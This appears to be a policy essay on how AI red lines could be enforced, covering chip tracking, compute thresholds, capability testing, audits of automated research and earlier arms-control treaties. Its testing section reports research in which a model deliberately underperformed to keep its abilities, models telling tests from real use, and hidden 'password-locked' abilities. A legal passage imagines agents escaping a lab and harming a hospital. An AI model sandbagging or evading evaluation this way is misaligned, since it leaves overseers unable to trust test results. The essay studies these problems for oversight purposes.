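US restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China give some evidence of how well governments can control hardware. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If 140,000 H100s were in one place, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in three weeks, though the smuggled chips probably went to many buyers. The wide range of the estimate shows how poorly outsiders can measure the trade.

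In December 2026, a federal indictment accused the head of a Chinese electronics company of conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China, according to CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026). He had worked with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. Prosecutors are also investigating Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. As the case illustrates, sales records may correctly name the first buyer without showing where the chips went next.

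The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements by companies, and signals from the chips themselves as options. To use signals, a trusted computer sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner than the signal's minimum travel time.

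The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

A weak mechanism could satisfy the Chip Security Act's requirement on paper. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, points out that under the text a House committee passed in March, any one of several mechanisms would be enough and the Commerce Department would choose. One option is "periodic" audits, which would give an owner time to move chips back before the auditors arrived, unless the department made the visits unannounced. The department would have up to a year after the law passed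 to impose the requirement.

The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill contained the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills. The Senate Armed Services Committee had released the negotiated text the day before, and Congress was on track to pass the bill within days.

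Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. China could still buy the previous-generation H200 if Washington approves the sale (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

Location checks would make undeclared foreign clusters easier to find, but they would not reveal what a chip is computing or who is using it over the internet. They also would not apply to a forbidden training run in the United States using chips that never left the country.

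### Why compute thresholds lose force

Even perfect knowledge of where every chip is and how much it computes would not keep a fixed compute threshold effective. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year. After t years, a run of C FLOP would then achieve what originally took

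C × 6^t FLOP.

After two years, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow a model as capable as one that took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train at the start. To keep the permitted capability constant, governments would have to halve the limit about every five months. After a little over two and a half years, the limit would be 10^22 FLOP, below which MIRI's draft requires no approval.

Hidden sites become harder to find at the same rate. A training run that occupies 10,000 H100s for a month would need only 100 of them after the same two and a half years, so a project that satellites could once have found would fit inside a shipping container. Chips missing from a new register would also become 36 times as useful in two years, even if no one added to them.

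An international ban might slow progress, because it would limit the large experiments in which researchers test many ideas. MIRI's draft also restricts research on efficient training. But progress could speed up under a compute threshold that didn't restrict research. IT之家 reported that Anthropic's McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even if training runs grow little.

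Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that figure includes reinforcement learning. backslashN considers this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner than the agreements' designers assumed. Anthropic's statement covers only "most" models, so the largest may have used more.

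An authority usually needs a developer's own records to know whether a model has crossed a legal compute threshold, because it cannot safely rely on public estimates. Outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used, according to McCandlish, even though it is one of the world's most closely watched AI companies. A chart that Our World in Data published in December 2026 has no compute figure for about half of the notable models it covers, including many of the newest leading ones. Its highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for GPT-6 Astra.

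### Ability gained after pretraining

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss (a model's error in predicting text) and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

Loss can miss large differences in capability, as the figures that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) takes from Kaplan's article show. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Such a limit could also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Anthropic thinks may be more dangerous, and a company could alter the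 measured loss by changing how it trains or tests a model.

A limit on total training FLOP can include reinforcement learning, but inspectors will find this kind of training harder to recognise. A model's attempts at practice tasks look much like its answers to customers' questions, and they become training when the developer uses the results to update the model's weights. Inspectors therefore have to track what happens to the model's output as well as measure how busy the chips are.

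Developers can get more ability from a model by using more computation when they run it, either letting it work longer on a problem or running many copies at once. Generating a token (a word or part of one) takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) for each parameter the model uses. With 10^24 FLOP, a model that uses 100 billion parameters could generate about five trillion tokens of reasoning, code and experimental plans. MIRI's draft forbids using that much computation to train a new model, but allows developers to use it to run a permitted one.

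Developers can also spread a training run across many sites. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect openly trained a model with 10 billion parameters on up to 112 H100s in five countries. The run took roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP, far less than a frontier run but above MIRI's threshold for monitoring. Harack and colleagues assume, pessimistically, that developers will eventually be able to train large models this way with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to cover small data centres too. Training across sites still leaves traces, such as heavy traffic between them, but each site may look ordinary on its own.

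### Can tests find a dangerous capability?

A test can show that a model can do something dangerous. A model that fails may still have the ability if the tester prompted it badly, gave it too few tools or allowed too few attempts. The tester also needs access to the model. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model on the European market, but no authority can test a model it does not know exists.

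Models can also underperform deliberately. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test and documents indicating that a score above 50% would lead to the removal of some of its abilities. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. The researchers created this incentive for a harmless task, but a dangerous-capability test creates much the same incentive if a high score can block a model's release.

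In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, to see whether they could tell the two apart. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be from a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved greatly since then and are probably better at this task too.

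Testers can sometimes uncover abilities that a model hides. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often recovered the ability without the password. This suggests that an authority should have the right to train the models it tests, as well as to question them. To test for dangerous abilities this way, though, the authority would need expert examples of what it wants to prevent, such as a working cyberattack.

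Testers can also build tests from real tasks, or compare test results with records of the model's behaviour in deployment. Harack and colleagues still list deliberate underperformance as an open problem in model evaluation.

### Automated research inside a company

Automated AI research uses the same buildings, chips and staff as ordinary development, so satellite images cannot show whether people or AI agents design the experiments. The evidence is in a company's internal records, and METR's review of Anthropic showed how much access and time an outsider needs to interpret them.

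Companies could routinely record the facts relevant to detection. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how each company divides its computing power. The division of computing power is the easiest of these to audit.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes such an audit. A company would log the owner, chips, data and purpose of every job, and classify each job as capabilities research or something else. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In the paper's illustration, a company that is not slowing down spends about two-thirds of its compute on capabilities research. Under a slowdown, it spends 20% on that research and half on serving customers.

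The company would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as harmless, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 5% of the compute used by projects in this category actually went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 79% of the time (1 − 0.95^30). The auditor would then have to recognise it, which may be difficult because a project to make models more reliable can also make them more capable.

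Dean and Larsen do not think this basic method could withstand a company determined to cheat. Among their main worries are that a company could do research on computers outside the audit or label capabilities work as something else. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, which would be precise enough to check a fall from two-thirds to 20%. No company has yet tried the system under pressure.

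An audit of compute allocation shows how much research a company does, but gives much less information about whether people or AI agents direct it. An inspector enforcing the British bill's ban on automated research would have to read instructions, approvals and agents' logs to establish whether people had made the important decisions. If AI agents wrote those records, the inspector would also need a reason to believe the records were accurate.

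### Which red lines are easiest to police?

| The red line forbids | Most useful evidence | Who has it | What can hide a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large training run | Chips, electricity and cooling | Chipmakers, utilities and foreign governments, as well as the developer | Small or scattered sites, and more efficient algorithms |
| A dangerous capability | Tests of the model | The developer, and any authority with access | Weak tests, or a model that holds back |
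| Automated AI research | Internal logs and staff | Almost only the company | Its resemblance to ordinary development |
| A banned use | The product, its customers and its victims | Often members of the public | Private use, or victims who never find out |

A large training run is the only one of the four that a rival state could probably detect without the developer's cooperation. This is a strong reason to base treaties on compute, even though the threshold is becoming less effective. Automated research is probably the hardest to detect from abroad. Harack and colleagues consider robust agreements against developing cyberweapons infeasible because states can build and store the weapons in secret, and a small team of researchers with AI agents could be similarly hard to detect.

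Ordinary law enforcement is better suited to banned uses than to banned training runs or research. A company that sells an app for making fake nude images has to advertise it, and someone who finds such a picture of herself can complain. With other banned uses, the victims don't know what is happening. An employer could run software that infers emotions from recorded calls, and workers would learn of it only if someone told them or an authority inspected the system. If the employer used a downloaded model on its own computers, the model's developer would have no record of the use.

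## What does the record of earlier bans and treaties show?

Governments have tried before to ban dangerous work that is hard to detect, including work on germ weapons, nerve gas and nuclear bombs. Some of these bans have largely held and others have failed, for reasons that are relevant to AI.

### Do treaties achieve their aims?

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not.

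In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman draw the lesson for policymakers that an enforcement mechanism was the only design choice that seemed able to improve the weaker treaties. The review also found that successful treaties worked mainly through norms and social pressure among governments, and less through slow legal processes. This gives some support to campaigners whose red lines have no legal force.

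But the studies have limits. Countries choose which treaties to join, so members and non-members may differ in other ways. If a treaty creates a norm that outsiders follow too, comparing the two groups will miss that effect. Statistical studies also need many countries and a measurable outcome, so they are a poor way to judge a ban on a weapon that only a few states could build.

States can enforce a trade treaty by retaliating in kind, an option that a ban on AI would lack. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions, and that one member can bring a claim against another that breaks its commitments. If the offender loses and still does not comply, the injured member can withdraw concessions of its own. The equivalent response to a forbidden training run would be another forbidden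 training run, which would make everyone less safe. Disarmament treaties need independent inspection because every state has an interest in whether each of the others complies.

Voluntary codes and treaties without penalties have a mixed record. In 2010 the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports that most informants in four high-income countries saw no significant change in policy as a result, after either eleven months or four years. The organisation's tobacco treaty has done better, although it has no penalties for states. According to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, Uruguay relied on it to defend its tobacco laws against a legal challenge. An AI treaty could likewise help a government defend its restrictions against a company,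 even if no international body enforced the treaty.

### Two weapons bans, with and without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins for hostile purposes. It is binding but has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its weapons programme anyway, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it. Much stronger evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin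 admitted to the programme in 1992, but Moscow never faced a penalty for it.

Biopreparat alone employed perhaps 30,000 people. If each independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of revealing the programme to a foreign government, the chance that at least one would do so was 95%. But it took about fifteen years for a senior insider to reveal it, which suggests that a police state can keep even a huge project largely secret.

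Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would endanger commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. AI companies could make the same objection to inspections of their data centres.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Members declare their stocks and relevant factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check them. By July 2023 members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. It helped that most armies no longer thought the weapons very useful.

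Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some of its capability. In 2017 it used sarin again, in the town of Khan Shaykhun. International investigators established that the government was responsible, and Russia then vetoed an extension of their mandate. OPCW members created a new investigating team by majority vote, and suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. The United States also fired missiles at Syrian targets in 2017, and did so again with Britain and France in 2018.

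None of this ended the programme before the government fell in December 2024. The next year, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been involved, several times as many as Syria had declared. Investigators had detected the breach and identified who was responsible, but Russia protected Syria from the Security Council. The investigation was able to continue because the OPCW decided by majority vote, which would not have been possible if Russia had held a veto there too. That counts against giving two countries a veto over every decision, as the MIRI draft does.

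The convention also lets any member request a challenge inspection of another, but no member did so in the convention's first 28 years. Governments may fear a retaliatory request or the embarrassment of finding nothing. An AI treaty that relied on challenge inspections could have the same problem.

### Nuclear safeguards

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids all other members to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) audits those other members' nuclear material. If a state diverts 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, in a form ready for use in a weapon, the agency aims to detect it within a month.

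This accounting works best at sites that a state has declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to ones that inspectors regularly visited, and the agency discovered its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. Governments responded by drafting an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but each state decides whether to accept it. In 1992, the agency's samples showed that North Korea had misreported its plutonium. Verification had succeeded, but North Korea still left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, despite sanctions and years of talks.

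An opposition group exposed a secret enrichment plant in Iran in 2002. Sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran agreed to limit enrichment, but the United States abandoned the agreement in 2018. The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards duties on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites later that month.

Even so, nuclear weapons have spread much less than many people expected. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and three of those, India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined the treaty. The treaty is only one reason so few countries have them. Weapons programmes are also expensive, and American alliances made them less attractive to countries such as Germany and Japan.

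### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful treaty of this kind. It phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Members may not trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join. Poorer countries received more time to comply and, from 1990, money to convert their factories. Every UN member state has joined, and production of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99%.

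In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of the banned substance CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. Measurements from South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and campaigners found foam manufacturers there that still used the chemical. Chinese authorities raided factories, and emissions soon fell.

Scientists detected this breach without access to any factory because the gas spreads through the atmosphere, but a forbidden training run emits nothing comparable. The offenders were also small firms that the Chinese government had little reason to protect, whereas a government might well itself have ordered a forbidden training run.

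### Cloned and gene-edited babies

No worldwide treaty bans cloning a human being or starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. The UN tried to negotiate a ban on reproductive cloning, but governments disagreed about whether it should also cover cloning for medical research, and in 2005 they settled for a non-binding declaration. National laws and professional norms restrict both practices instead.

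In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited creating gene-edited babies but set no criminal penalty. A journalist had found the experiment in a public registry of clinical trials. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans and had not stopped him or alerted the public. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China made creating gene-edited babies a crime from 2021.

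There is no confirmed case of a cloned human, and few scientists seem to have wanted to follow He Jiankui in creating gene-edited babies. Scientists depend on their colleagues' good opinion, and parents who fear passing on a disease can usually have embryos screened instead. He Jiankui also wanted recognition, so he could not have kept his work secret for long. A company that automated its AI research, by contrast, would have good reason to keep that secret.

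### Which of these features does AI share?

| | Scarce inputs | Visible facilities | Substitutes for what the ban covers | Military value | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | No | Rarely | Other weapons | Uncertain | Slow for decades, now faster |
| Chemical weapons | Partly | Sometimes | Other weapons | Low for modern armies | Slow |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Often | Protection by an ally | Very high | Slow |
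| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Few producers | Emissions are measurable | Yes | Low | Slow |
| Gene-edited babies | No | No | Embryo screening | Low | Fast |
| Frontier AI training | Yes, advanced chips | Yes, for large sites | Only for some purposes | High | Very fast |

Frontier AI most resembles nuclear technology in its inputs and facilities. This resemblance may not last, because the amount of material needed for a bomb is roughly fixed, while the computation needed for a given level of AI ability has been falling to about a sixth each year. If the uranium needed for a bomb fell at the same rate, the IAEA's benchmark of 25 kg would drop to about 4 kg after one year and 0.7 kg after two.

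Substitutes for the banned chemicals helped the Montreal Protocol because a refrigerator works just as well with another coolant. Specialised AI models could replace general ones for some tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. But companies and armies want general models because these can do so many things, and nobody knows how to build one that is equally useful but cannot help with anything dangerous.

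Military value may be the hardest obstacle to a ban. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had deployed them widely, and the ban has been easy to keep because few armies wanted the weapon. States also leave bans they once accepted when they feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the treaty against landmines in 2025 and 2026 because they feared Russia.

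### An atomic energy agency for AI?

Chesterman (2021), a law professor in Singapore, imagines an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the IAEA, and the organisers of the Global Call want something similar. The comparison has strengths. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the non-proliferation treaty together during the Cold War, which shows that rivals can agree on limits when both fear the alternative. The IAEA inspects civilian industry while protecting commercial secrets, and the treaty offers help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology to countries that give up the weapons. An AI agreement could offer access to chips and safe models in the same way.

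A more ambitious plan failed, however. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would control uranium from the mine onwards, with no veto to protect a state that broke the rules (Chesterman 2025, reviewing Waqar Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order*). The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and the plan collapsed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. Countries that lead in AI might accept similar terms, but an agreement that exempted them would not cover most frontier development.

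The comparison with nuclear technology is weaker in other ways too. The same AI model can help a chemist design a medicine or a poison, whereas a reactor and a bomb are different objects. Thieves can copy a model's weights in hours without removing the original, which is impossible with plutonium. Private companies also expect to earn enormous sums from frontier AI, while nobody sells nuclear weapons to the public. SCL's *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that international law is badly suited to dealing with private companies' power. The argument is persuasive up to a point, but the Montreal Protocol did transform a private industry through national laws that the treaty obliged governments to pass.

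A narrower nuclear precedent, the duty to report accidents, looks more achievable for AI. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all began with limited, practical measures to reduce risk. It suggests a common definition of a critical AI incident and a reporting deadline of about 72 hours. Governments can agree on such rules quickly after a scare. Five months after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, they adopted a convention that obliges states to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. A duty to report would not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI model, but it would spread the information needed for a later ban.

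### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes it as the first binding international treaty on AI, and says it covers systems from design to decommissioning.

The Council of Europe's AI convention does not yet bind any state. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only one ratification, the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including three Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member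 state, so at least four more signatories must ratify, including three member states.

Even then, the convention will leave out much of what worries advocates of red lines. It does not apply to national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It mostly exempts research and development on systems that nobody can use yet, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each state chooses whether to apply its rules to private companies or to deal with companies through "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU declared that it will implement the convention for companies through the AI Act, so ratification adds little to companies' existing duties there.

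The convention will rely for supervision on a conference of the parties, national oversight bodies and governments' reports on themselves. It will have no inspectors and no court to hear complaints. Experience in public health suggests that such self-reporting may be unreliable. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* points out that governments can manipulate the self-assessments that are the main check on international health rules, and that few use the voluntary outside evaluations meant to correct them.

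### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed weapons that choose and attack targets without human control since 2014, longer than they have discussed any other AI red line. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* calls AI's effect on armed conflict "ripe for public regulation at the international level". In 2023 UN Secretary-General Guterres asked states to conclude a binding agreement by 2026.

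They missed that target in November. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and which makes decisions by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. Guterres asked the delegates for a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations. After a week in Geneva, the conference agreed only to work on a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

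The dispute was partly over wording. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) recounts that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate". Under the final text, states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which leaves open whether the result will be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the outcome a "significant achievement". It keeps the major military powers in the talks, but they can use the same veto in 2028.

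Most governments want to go further. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and three voted against. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the consensus forum, as governments did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could contain clear prohibitions and might restrain some states that never signed it. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both earlier bans and would probably stay out of this one.

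### What existing international law already requires

Because new treaties take so long, some lawyers look to the law that already binds every state. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026) that the warnings AI executives issued in September 2026 require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

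Such efforts could build on existing international law. According to an analysis on the legal website Just Security, states may not use AI agents to cause physical harm in other countries or interfere in their democratic processes. States also arguably have a duty of due diligence, which means taking reasonable care that AI agents developed or deployed on their territory do not harm other states, or companies and people abroad. Suppose that agents escaped from a laboratory in California and shut down a hospital in Japan. Japan could argue that the United States had broken international law if it had known of the danger and done nothing, even though no treaty mentions rogue AI.

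*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, argues that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. It bases this duty on the right to life, read together with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay when harm could be irreversible. Many governments dispute that this principle is a general rule of law, so a court might not accept the argument.

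Some existing duties are firmer. The Biological Weapons Convention applies whether or not a state used AI to design the weapon, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to have laws against private groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* proposes that governments clarify these instruments to require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, instead of negotiating a new treaty. Governments could similarly declare that Resolution 1540 requires safeguards on AI models able to help make a pathogen. According to the paper, even a clarification is likely to be difficult in today's politics.

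Lawyers can do some of this work without waiting for governments. Koh belongs to the Oxford Process, a group that has published statements on how international law applies to cyberattacks, each signed by more than 100 experts. The group plans to address AI as well, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. Its statements are not binding, but they can make a vague duty more precise, and a government can cite them when accusing another of a breach.

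Bringing such an accusation to court is harder. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented, either in advance or for that dispute. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given it. A country harmed by an American or Chinese model could still take countermeasures, such as suspending a treaty obligation it owes to the other state. International law allows this if it is proportionate and does not involve force. But a small country would risk more by retaliating than the United States or China would.
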